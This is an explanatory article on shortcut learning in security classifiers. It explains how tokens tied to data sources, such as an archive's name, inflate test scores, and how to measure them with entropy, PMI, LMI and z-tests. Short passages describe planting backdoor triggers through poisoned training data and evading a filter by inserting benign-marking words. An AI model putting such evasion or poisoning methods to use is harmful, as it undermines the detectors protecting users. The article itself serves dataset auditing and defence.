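# Shortcut learning in security classifiers: tokens that track the class but not the threat

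## What does it mean for a security classifier to take a shortcut?

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as emails, chatbot prompts or network connections into harmful and benign. Its developers usually collect examples, label each one, and let a learning algorithm work out which properties of the input go with which label. Sometimes the algorithm settles on a property that goes with the label only in those examples. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, trained a phishing filter partly on the archived mail of Enron, the Houston energy company that collapsed in 2001. The words "enron", "houston" and "vince", an employee's first name, were among those that counted most heavily towards an email being legitimate. Mentioning Houston doesn't make a phishing email any safer, but the filter still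 classified 95.41% of its test emails correctly.

### Training and testing

The input to such a filter is a list of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In network traffic, it is the value of one field in a packet's header, the part that holds addresses and delivery instructions. Each token supplies a feature, a number the algorithm can calculate with. In the simplest case, the number is 1 if the token occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Developers give each example a label, or class, which here is either attack or benign.

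Chakravorty and colleagues got their best result from logistic regression, a simple and long-established kind of classifier. It multiplies every feature x by a weight β, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(attack | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities fit the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. A word that appears mostly in legitimate mail ends up with a negative weight, so its presence lowers the probability of an attack. The procedure uses only words and labels, and nothing in it represents deception. Neural networks compute something much more complex than a weighted sum, but they are also trained to fit labels.

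Developers hold back some examples to test whether a classifier works on unfamiliar mail. Chakravorty and colleagues pooled three public datasets, trained on a random 80% of the emails and tested on the other 20%. This is common practice in machine learning, and it means the test emails come from the same archives, years and companies as the training emails. Enron's mail was in both the training and test sets, so "enron" was as good a sign of legitimacy in the test as it had been in training. A high score on a same-source test is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on mail from any other firm.

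The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right. Security teams usually need more detail. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks in the first place. With recall R, false positive rate F and base rate b:

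precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. With one attack for every hundred benign inputs, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, a precision of just under 50%. On a test set divided evenly between the classes, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Attacks can be much rarer in live systems. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for catching rogue or compromised employees at Google, where a false positive rate of 0.1% is already too high because it would produce 10,000 alerts from 10 million events a day. A shortcut that raises the false positive rate by even a fraction of a percentage point in deployment can therefore make a detector useless.

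### The definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test pictures with the same layout, so the score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position.

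A security classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the available data but does not capture the intended concept, such as deceptive purpose or malicious behaviour. Without that reliance, the flaw is in the data, not the model. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define a spurious correlation as a property of the data that becomes a shortcut only once a model bases its decisions on it. They add that the strength of a correlation has no bearing on whether it is spurious, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. A regularity that comes from the way people collected, generated or labelled the data is an artefact, which can also be present in a dataset without any particular model using it.

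Arp and colleagues ran an experiment in which all three conditions hold. They trained a detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 benign apps from Google's Play store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com was among the five features the detector weighted most heavily toward benign, though it indicates only where an app came from, not what the app does. When the team repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from the Play store, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. Recall may have fallen partly because malware in the Play store is harder to catch, so the weight on the address is more direct evidence of a shortcut.

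### Overfitting, leakage and backdoors

Overfitting is the more familiar failure. An overfitted model has latched on to peculiarities of single training examples, say a typing error in one phishing email, and these do not recur. A same-source test exposes the problem, which is the reason for holding examples back at all. A shortcut does recur in the held-back examples, so the same precaution lets it through. Geirhos and colleagues order decision rules by the tests they pass:

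| What the model has learned | Training examples | Same-source test | Data from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiarities of single examples (overfitting) | passes | fails | fails |
| A shortcut | passes | passes | fails |
| The intended concept | passes | passes | passes |

Leakage is harder to distinguish from a shortcut. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. The word "enron" is not leakage, because it really is in the email and a live filter is allowed to read the text. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of leakage in models that identify the website or application behind encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had split their data packet by packet, so packets from the same flow, meaning one network conversation,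 landed in both the training set and the test set. A model could then find the answer by recognising the flow. Published accuracies had reached 98%. When Zhao and colleagues kept each flow entirely in one set, five of the published models scored between 28% and 44% on a task with 120 websites.

The term "shortcut" sometimes covers data leakage too. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the flow-recognising rule, and *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists "data-leakage identifiers" as one type of shortcut feature in network traffic. It is still useful to distinguish leakage from other shortcuts because the remedies differ. A cleaner split removes the kind of leakage that Zhao and colleagues found, but randomly re-splitting the same archives does not remove a word that marks one of them.

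A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker adds a small number of examples to the training data, each with a trigger, such as a small coloured patch in an image, and the label the attacker wants. The trained model works normally until the trigger appears. Steinmann and colleagues treat the trigger as another spurious correlation, one that an adversary created deliberately. But an attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut equally well, without tampering with the training data. If a logistic regression classifier has a negative weight for "enron", adding that word to a phishing email lowers the email's score, whether the weight was planted or learned by accident.

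### Entropy, and two senses of "low-entropy"

Many shortcut tokens are dull things: a company name, a fixed header value, a stock phrase. Entropy gives a way of describing them. It measures how uncertain one is about a value before seeing it, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a field X whose values x occur with probabilities p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A field that always holds the same value has an entropy of 0. A byte that takes each of its 256 values equally often has the maximum entropy, 8 bits, and encrypted data comes close to that. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, measured 7.97 and 7.95 bits per byte in the contents of two collections of encrypted traffic.

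A token can be called "low-entropy" for two different reasons. It may be nearly constant across the whole dataset. For example, if a protocol-version field is 4 in every flow, its entropy H(X) is 0 and it can't help distinguish attacks from benign traffic. Or the token may be nearly constant within each class but differ between classes. If a field is 64 in every attack and 128 in every benign flow, with equal numbers of each, its overall entropy is 1 bit, but its entropy within each class is 0 and the field alone is enough to identify the class.

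When attacks are rare, a field that perfectly marks the class can look almost constant if judged by entropy alone. If attacks make up only 1% of the data, H(X) for the same field drops to about 0.08 bits. Wang and colleagues rank header fields by their statistical association with the label after discarding constant and low-entropy fields. Discarding a truly constant field does no harm, but on a dataset with few attacks, a poorly chosen threshold could remove a perfect shortcut before anyone has examined it.

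High-entropy identifiers cause a different problem, because a model can memorise them. A browser cookie, for example, is often a long random string that a website uses to recognise one returning visitor. Network traffic contains similar identifiers. TCP, the protocol behind much internet traffic, numbers the data in each conversation from a random starting point, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that the two running numbers in a packet together place its flow in a space of about 64 bits. Hardly any two flows share a region of that space, so the numbers carry no information about attacks in general. Memorising them helps a model only when the same flows appear in the test data. In *SoK*, a survey of classifiers for encrypted traffic, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) blame such session-specific random values when models do well on test data but fail to generalise.

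Network addresses and port numbers take many values, but a given value may occur in only one class. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports that in one dataset of application traffic, on average 87% of flow identifiers, here combinations of port numbers and protocol, belonged to a single application. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one model that had to name the application behind each flow scored 60.04% without addresses, ports and protocol, and 85.23% with them, on a measure that combines precision and recall and averages over the classes. They kept all packets from a flow on the same side of the train-test split, so the gain cannot have come from recognising packets of a flow seen in training. The identifiers must have recurred across flows.

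### Why security is exposed

Shortcuts can arise in any field that trains classifiers, but security data poses particular difficulties. Attacks are rare, so a random sample of live traffic may contain hardly any, and developers have to get them from elsewhere. Realistic benign data is also hard to get because it consists of people's mail, documents and browsing. The Enron archive, which was released through legal investigations of the company, is one of the few large public collections of real email, according to *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025). Kantchelian and colleagues knew of no public dataset suitable for detecting insider threats in large organisations. A widely used substitute simulates the benign activity, and they warn that the predictability of this activity may make false positive rates look lower than they would be in a large firm.

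Malicious and legitimate emails in a training set often come from different sources. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) draws on 2.9 million usable phishing emails obtained through an industry coalition, with recipients' addresses and reporting details removed for privacy. Anyone training a filter on such a collection must get legitimate mail from somewhere else. The dataset behind *PhishSigma++* (2026), a detector of malicious email, combines sources in this way. It holds 29,142 emails, half of them malicious. Enron supplied only benign mail, the Phishing Pot and Nazario archives supplied only phishing, and only SpamAssassin supplied both. About 83% of the emails therefore come from a single-class source, and a model that could recognise the source could label all of these correctly.

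Security classifiers also face adversaries who may exploit their shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise hospital systems, for instance by a metal token visible on their X-ray scans, and made reasonably good predictions from how common pneumonia was in each. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, even though nobody was trying to fool it. Phishers write their own emails and intruders choose much of what their traffic contains, so they can often change the features a classifier relies on. Arp and colleagues advise developers to assume, in most cases, an adaptive adversary who studies the detector and searches for weaknesses. They note that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade.

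It is not well known how often published detectors depend on shortcuts. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found spurious correlations in 20% of them. This figure is better read as a minimum, because the reviewers could not always tell whether a paper had the problem if it did not try to explain its model's decisions.

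## How can one token separate the classes without capturing the concept?

A classifier can score very well using a single token if that token is common in one class and rare in the other. Suppose a company has collected 10,000 messages, including 500 attacks (a base rate of 5%), and one token occurs in 450 of the attacks and 19 of the benign messages. If the developers generated most of the attacks on one test machine, the token could be a header value that the machine's mail program adds to every message it sends.

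| | Attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token present | 450 | 19 | 469 |
| Token absent | 50 | 9,481 | 9,531 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A crude detector flags exactly the messages that contain the token. It catches 450 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 90%. Of its 469 alarms, 450 are correct, a precision of 96%. It also correctly passes 9,481 benign messages, so it classifies 9,931 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 99.3%. These figures depend only on how many messages in each class contain the token, regardless of what the token means.

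The token appears in 90% of attacks and 0.2% of benign messages. If both rates held in live use but only one message in 1,000 were an attack, the token's precision would drop to 31%.

### How much the token reveals about the label

Entropy puts a number on the token's usefulness. Before anyone looks at a message, the uncertainty about its label is

H(Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

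The token appears in 4.69% of messages, so its entropy is about 0.27 bits. Entropy alone doesn't indicate whether the token helps separate the classes, because a token scattered at random over 469 messages would have the same entropy, though only about 23 of those messages would be attacks.

Mutual information measures how far knowledge of the token reduces the uncertainty about the label:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

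Among the 469 messages with the token, nearly all are attacks, and the remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.245 bits. Among the 9,531 without it, nearly all are benign, and the uncertainty is 0.047 bits. The average, weighted by message count, is 0.057 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.286 − 0.057, or about 0.23 bits, so the token removes about 80% of the uncertainty about the label.

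The percentage is easier to interpret than the figure in bits, because a rare class has little entropy to remove. A textbook example from the Stanford NLP Group uses 801,948 news articles, of which 190 are about poultry. The word "export" occurs in 49 of those 190 and in 27,652 of the others, so it is more than seven times as common in poultry articles. Its mutual information with the poultry label is only 0.00011 bits, but that is about 3.5% of the label's entropy of 0.0032 bits.

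Dunning (1993) points out in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* that estimates of mutual information made directly from counts tend to be too high when the counts are low. A header field with thousands of possible values, most of them seen once or twice, can seem informative for this reason alone. A variant called adjusted mutual information subtracts the amount that chance would produce.

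### Pointwise and local mutual information

Mutual information averages over all four cells of the table. Someone looking for suspicious tokens usually wants to know about one cell, such as token present and message an attack. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(t, y) = log₂ [P(t, y) / (P(t) P(y))] = log₂ [P(y | t) / P(y)]

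In the example, 96% of the messages with the token are attacks, compared with 5% of all messages. The ratio is about 19, and its base-2 logarithm is about 4.3 bits.

Church and Hanks introduced the measure to the study of vocabulary in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, using it to find words that tend to occur together, such as "doctor" and "nurse". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) applied it to words and labels. They studied SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers had written each second sentence to fit a requested label. A simple classifier that never saw the first sentence still labelled 67% of the pairs correctly, about twice the score from always guessing the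 most common label.

"Sleeping" and "cat" were among the words with the highest PMI for contradiction. "Sleeping" contradicts any activity in the first sentence, and "cat" probably ranked high because many of the first sentences described pictures of dogs. Neither word has anything to do with contradiction as such. But none of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction occurred in more than 3.2% of that class's sentences, so a high PMI does not imply the 90% coverage of the worked example.

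PMI also ranks rare tokens too high. If 5% of messages are attacks, a token's PMI with the attack class can be at most log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits, and it reaches that maximum when every message containing it is an attack. A typo that occurs only once, in an attack, therefore outranks the token that identifies 450 attacks. Church and Hanks ignored pairs of words seen together five times or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to their raw counts before computing PMI, so that one or two occurrences hardly changed the result.

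Another remedy is to multiply PMI by how often the token and the class occur together. The result is local mutual information, or LMI:

LMI(t, y) = P(t, y) × PMI(t, y)

For the worked example, LMI is 0.045 × 4.26, or about 0.19 bits. LMI is one of four terms, one for each cell of the table, that add up to mutual information: 0.192 − 0.009 − 0.016 + 0.063 = 0.230.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, chose LMI to find phrases that were both frequent and closely tied to a label in FEVER, a collection of factual claims that a model must check against evidence. "Did not" ranked first for refuted claims, and the evidence refuted 83% of the training claims that contained it. But LMI can rank a common phrase above a more predictive one. "To be" ranked eighth, ahead of "unable to", because it was much more common, even though only 50% of its occurrences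 were in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". Role and Nadif, in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, also mention that correcting for rarity can push overly general words to the top.

Security researchers now use LMI too. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) computed it for the training data of WildGuard. WildGuard is a safeguard model, a classifier that screens a chatbot's prompts or replies for harmful content. The five tokens most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". PMI would probably have ranked such common words below many rarer ones.

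In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) deliberately strengthen PMI's bias towards rare words by subtracting a penalty for frequency. They reason that in film reviews a common word such as "good" bears on the verdict, while a rarer one such as "Nolan", a director's name, merely tends to appear alongside praise. They wanted to find words they could scatter through a dataset to stop models learning from it. The penalty looks risky for auditing security data, because it would lower the rank of a large archive's name, which can be among the most common words in its class.

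### The z-statistic

Neither PMI nor LMI shows whether an association could be an accident. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test of proportions for this. Let n be the number of messages that contain the token, p̂ the share of them that belong to the class, and p₀ the share one would expect if token and class were unrelated:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

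The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between the observed and expected shares.

Gardner and colleagues worked with balanced data and set p₀ to one half for two classes and one third for three. That would be a mistake on most security data. A token with no association at all, seen in 100 messages of which 95 are benign, would get a z of 9 in favour of benign. The sensible null value is the class's share of the dataset, which *CKBP v2* (2023), a study of a test set for commonsense reasoning, uses in its own check for artefacts. For attacks in the worked example that is the base rate, 0.05:

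z = (0.9595 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95 / 469) ≈ 90

A z above 3 is already unusual for a single test, so chance is not a credible explanation here.

The next table compares the token with three others in the same 10,000 messages. Each token's figures refer to the class in which it is more common.

| Token | Attacks with it | Benign with it | PMI (bits) | LMI (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
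| The worked example | 450 | 19 | 4.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 90 |
| A typing error seen once | 1 | 0 | 4.32 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 4.4 |
| A common word, slightly skewed | 300 | 4,700 | 0.26 | 0.008 | 0.0015 | 3.2 |
| The name of a benign archive | 0 | 1,900 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 10 |

The archive name appears only in benign messages, and in a fifth of them. Yet its PMI is the lowest in the table, because 95% of all messages are benign and the ratio inside the logarithm therefore cannot exceed 1/0.95. When data is imbalanced, ranking tokens by PMI in a separate list for each class keeps the majority class's markers from ranking below tokens that co-occur with the minority class by chance.

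The common word has a z of 3.2 but is nearly useless to a classifier, because 6% of the messages containing it are attacks, instead of 5%. With ten times as many messages in the same proportions, its z would rise to 10 and its mutual information would not change. A large z can thus mean a strong association or merely a large sample. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* makes a similar point about G², a test statistic that Dunning recommended for counting words. G² equals 2N times the mutual information, where N is the sample size and logarithms are natural, so it also grows with the sample. Mutual information is better for comparing datasets of different sizes.

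Common words can matter even when they are only weakly associated with a label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, though a search by PMI would have missed them. To test whether trained models had learned such associations, Gardner and colleagues fed a model single words with no surrounding sentence. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Single words are an unnatural input, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in a full sentence.

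The test is unreliable for rare tokens, as the typing error shows with a z of 4.4 after a single sighting. The formula assumes that chance deviations follow a bell curve, in which case a z of 4.4 should occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The true probability that one sighting falls in an attack is 1 in 20. Dunning gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to trust the bell curve only when np₀(1 − p₀) exceeds 5. At a base rate of 5%, that requires at least 106 messages with the token. *CKBP v2* excludes words seen fewer than 20 times, a cut-off that would be too low here. For tokens that appear in fewer than 106 messages, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly.

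### Combinations of tokens

All these measures score one token at a time, so they can miss a shortcut made of several tokens. For example, two header values might each appear in half of the attacks and half of the benign messages, but every attack has both values or neither, and every benign message has exactly one. Each value alone then has a PMI, mutual information and z of zero, even though the two together identify the class perfectly.

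Less extreme cases occur in real data. *GrASP* (2021) describes a program that searches for multi-word patterns, which can include grammatical roles and word meanings. On SNLI, PMI had picked out "outside" and "outdoors" as separate signs of the entailment label, which means that the second sentence follows from the first. The program found a single pattern, a noun followed by a form of "to be" and then any word for being outside, and 97% of the sentences that matched it had the entailment label.

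A dataset can therefore contain shortcuts even if tests of each individual token find none. Gardner and colleagues argue that the meaning of language lies in combinations of words, and that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. The second claim is disputable for security data.

### What happens when the token disappears

Suppose the next 500 attacks come from a different machine and lack the token, while the benign messages stay the same. The one-token detector now catches none of them and still raises its 19 false alarms. Recall falls from 90% to zero, but accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 94.8%, because the detector is still right about 9,481 benign messages. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95.0%.

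Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the detector had become slightly worse. Recall shows the failure clearly, as does balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of attacks and benign messages classified correctly), which drops from 94.9% to 49.9%. Most real classifiers, like the Android malware detector that Arp and colleagues tested, also use other features, so removing one token rarely reduces recall to zero.

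### Tokens that look pure by chance

An auditor might start by listing every token that occurs in only one class. In an imbalanced dataset, most of the tokens on that list will be there by chance. If 95% of messages are benign, a token that is unrelated to the label and occurs in ten messages has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of occurring only in benign ones. In a balanced dataset, that probability is about 1 in 1,000.

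Any one token is much less likely to appear only in attacks than only in benign messages, but a vocabulary contains many tokens. If 5% of messages are attacks, a token seen three times has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, of appearing only in attacks. Among 50,000 such tokens, about six would do so by chance, and nearly 43,000 would appear only in benign messages.

Rare tokens on this scale are normal in text. Moore counted 52,921 distinct words in 500,000 English sentences from the Canadian parliament. About a third of them occurred only once, and 60.5% occurred five times or fewer.

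### Correcting for many tests

The six accidental attack tokens are an example of the multiple comparisons problem. At a significance level of 1%, a test raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time when there is nothing to find. That rate is tolerable for one token, but across 50,000 tokens it allows up to 500 false alarms on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests at or below that level. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a level of 1%, so each word had to pass at 0.01/28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million (a z of about 5). With 50,000 tokens, the threshold is a z of about 5.1. The worked example and the archive name pass it easily, while the typing error and the skewed word fail.

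Under exact probabilities, a token that occurs only in attacks must appear six times to reach significance at the corrected threshold of 0.01/50,000, while a token that occurs only in benign messages must appear 301 times. The label of a small benign source, perhaps one that supplied 200 messages, could therefore occur only in benign messages and still not reach significance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m tokens by p-value, the probability of an association at least that strong arising by chance, and compares the i-th smallest with i × α/m, where α is the analyst's chosen level. As *Backbone extraction through statistical edge filtering* explains, this limits the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged tokens, rather than the chance of making any false discovery. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, written for biologists who test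 many genes at once, favors this approach because it misses fewer real effects. It also suits a dataset audit, where a person reviews the flagged tokens and can discard a few chance associations.

Moore suggests a more direct check, which is to compare the number of associations found with the number expected by chance. In the parliamentary text, each English sentence had a French translation. If an English word and a French word each occur only once, they have a 1 in 500,000 chance of landing in the same sentence pair by accident. Even at those odds, about 783 of the 391 million such word pairs would coincide by chance. Moore found 19,312, which implies that roughly 4% were accidents. Similarly, an auditor who expected six attack-only tokens by chance and found 600 could conclude that about 99% of them had some other cause.

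These calculations treat messages as independent, but attackers often send the same template many times with small changes. If all 450 attacks with the token came from one campaign, the auditor would in effect have seen the token once, and a z of 90 would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Removing near-duplicates before counting reduces the problem.

### Same counts, different causes

A token that passes every test is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it may still be an artefact. The token in the worked example is a header value from a test machine. If it were instead a command the attack needs, the table of counts could be exactly the same, and the recall, mutual information and z would then be the same too. Yet only the command would still help detect attacks from other machines. None of these numbers shows whether the association would hold elsewhere, because all of them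 come from the same 10,000 messages.

Collecting more data in the same way does not settle the matter. Gardner and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose that a word is equally common in two classes, but that whoever gathers the examples throws away those that pair the word with the second class, with probability r. Among the examples that remain, the share of the word's appearances in the first class is

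P(first class | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5 the share is 67%, and with r = 1 it is 100%. The share does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger collection only gives a more precise estimate of the biased share, and therefore a larger z. A source that supplies only one class has much the same effect as r = 1 on any word that marks it, because the dataset contains no examples from that source in the other class.

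Test examples from the same collection as the training data tend to have the same bias. In FEVER's development set, which researchers use for testing, 90% of the claims with "did not" were refuted, even more than in training. Schuster and colleagues then wrote new claims and evidence so that each phrase appeared equally often with both labels. BERT, a language model they had trained on FEVER, scored 86.2% on the development set but 58.3% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They suspect that the give-away phrases caused the drop. Other factors may have contributed, since reweighting the training data to reduce the phrases' influence raised the score on the new pairs by only 3.3 points.

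## How does the way data is collected create such tokens?

Many artefacts arise because attacks and benign examples come from different sources. Each source leaves traces in the data it supplies. A mail archive adds its own header lines, a company's email mentions its staff, and a test machine always sends from the same address. When one source supplies most of the attacks and another most of the benign examples, these traces separate the classes, even if every label is correct.

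### From source to class

Let s stand for the source of a message and y for its class. Suppose a token depends only on the source, so that within any one source it is equally common among attacks and benign messages. Its class-conditional frequency, the share of messages in class y that contain it, is then

P(t | y) = Σₛ P(t | s) P(s | y)

Here P(t | s) is the share of messages from source s that contain the token, and P(s | y) is the share of class y that comes from source s. Only P(s | y) depends on the class, so any association between the token and the label comes from the classes having different mixes of sources.

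The 10,000 messages in the earlier worked example could have come from two archives. Archive A supplies 90% of the attacks and 0.2% of the benign messages, and its software adds the token to every message. Archive B supplies the rest, all without the token.

| | Attacks | Benign | Base rate within the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive A (always has the token) | 450 | 19 | 96% |
| Archive B (never has the token) | 50 | 9,481 | 0.5% |

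The formula gives

P(t | attack) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

P(t | benign) = 1 × 0.002 + 0 × 0.998 = 0.002

These frequencies gave the one-token detector a recall of 90% and a precision of 96%. Within archive A, the token can't distinguish attacks from benign messages, because all 450 attacks and all 19 benign messages contain it.

A rarer trace can be just as precise. If archive A stamped only a tenth of its messages at random, the token would appear in 9% of attacks and 0.02% of benign messages. The ratio would still be 450 to 1, so about 96% of the messages with the token would be attacks. Recall would fall to 9%, but a classifier can combine many rare traces. If ten independent traces each appeared in a tenth of archive A's messages, about 65% of those messages would contain at least one.

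With two sources, the difference between the classes is a product:

P(t | attack) − P(t | benign) = [P(t | A) − P(t | B)] × [P(A | attack) − P(A | benign)]

In the example, this is 1 × 0.898. The association disappears if either bracket is zero. Suppose archive A supplied 30% of the attacks and 30% of the benign messages, or 150 and 2,850. The token would then appear in 3,000 messages, of which 5% would be attacks, the same as in the whole dataset. It would still identify the archive perfectly, but knowing the archive would no longer help predict the class. The archives can differ in size as long as they have the same base rate.

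*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder case from medicine. The researchers pooled clinical notes from two sources to predict which notes recorded drug abuse. It was recorded in 41.1% of the University of Washington's notes and 19.8% of the other source's, probably because of how the notes had been selected. By the formula, a word found in every Washington note and nowhere else would occur in 74% of the positive notes and 50% of the negative ones. The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on a similar mixture and then changed each source's share of positive notes in the test data. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.95 to 0.87 as more of the positive notes came from the source that had supplied few of them in training. The drop is modest, presumably because many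 words in the notes do concern drugs.

### Single-class sources

Security datasets often use sources that contain only one class, such as the Enron and Nazario email archives and the purely malicious Nigerian Fraud collection, all of which *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) lists. For such a source s, P(s | y) is zero for one class, so any token unique to the source perfectly marks the other class.

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) describes an example long known to malware researchers. Most work in the field took its benign programs from a clean installation of Microsoft Windows, plus a few common applications, and its malware from a separate archive. Models trained this way learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", and did not generalise to files that an antivirus company had gathered to represent real machines. Models trained on the company's files did generalise to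 the Windows collection, so the failure did not happen simply because the two collections were too different.

A classifier given only the source of each sample can show how well the source predicts the label. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) compares such a classifier with a neural network that assigned skulls to 16 gene labels, each found in only one study. The network was right 84.8% of the time, and the simple classifier, which used only each specimen's study and strain, was right 72.0% of the time. The 72.0% figure does not measure how much the network relied on traces of the study, because the network could have reached many of the same answers from the shape of the skulls.

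### Other routes

Such tokens can arise when the data for each class comes from different times or machines. If the benign apps in a dataset are newer than the malicious ones, a function that Android introduced in between will appear only in the benign apps. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden et al., 2024) warns that a classifier can then learn to tell periods apart instead of recognising malware. Testbed addresses and recording times can create the same kind of shortcut in network data.

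Collecting benign and malicious apps from different periods does not always raise a classifier's score. Kan and colleagues tested Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, on such data. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.30, compared with 0.47 when the periods matched and all training apps were older than the test apps. An artefact raises the score only when it also appears in the test data, and can otherwise cause extra errors.

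Labeling creates such tokens when the labels come from a field the model can see. Suppose a company labels every email from a blocklisted sender as phishing, and the model is given the sender's address. The model can reproduce the labels by learning the blocklist, without learning anything about deception. Balancing the data sources would not help, because the address determines the label within every source. A test set labeled the same way would also count the model as correct when it repeats the blocklist's mistakes.

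When labels come from antivirus software, a detector that is given the same strings as the scanners may partly learn the scanners' rules. Kan and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it and as benign if none did, and left out the roughly 9% of apps in between. Such a threshold makes labels more reliable but does not remove this risk.

**Templates and generators.** If a script opens every attack with the same sentence, that sentence marks the attacks. The same can happen when a script generates the benign class. *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026), a dataset of dangerous email attachments, uses 10,000 benign Excel files generated by a script with randomly chosen topics and values, because it was hard to collect enough genuine ones. It takes 10,000 malicious files from a public malware repository. Any default setting that the script left in all its files could identify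 the benign class.

When a language model writes all the examples of one class, it can leave stock phrases in them, which is a concern with synthetic safety prompts. It is often hard to tell how much of the material was generated. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published systems and notes that researchers who used templates or models to expand a collection of attacks rarely reported the ratio of derived to original examples or the number of duplicates.

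Altering only one class of files can create shortcut tokens. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) released about 10 million malicious Windows programs for research, after setting two header fields to zero to disarm them. This is a sensible precaution, but if someone trains a detector on the raw files alongside ordinary benign programs, the two zeroed fields become tokens that mark the malware almost perfectly and have nothing to do with its behaviour.

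Experiments on detectors of AI-generated images provide evidence that models use such traces. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes GenImage, a dataset in which the real pictures are JPEGs, a compressed format, and the generated pictures are uncompressed. When researchers compressed the generated pictures, detectors trained on the dataset classified many more of them as real. Compression might have destroyed the traces left by the generators, so the researchers also compressed uncompressed real photographs from another dataset. The stronger the compression, the more often the detectors correctly classified these photographs as real.

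The same mismatch can distort a test even if no model has learned it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines detectors that need no training on labelled images. One of them seemed to improve when the researchers compressed all the test images, because the real images had already been through JPEG compression and the extra round initially harmed them less than the generated ones.

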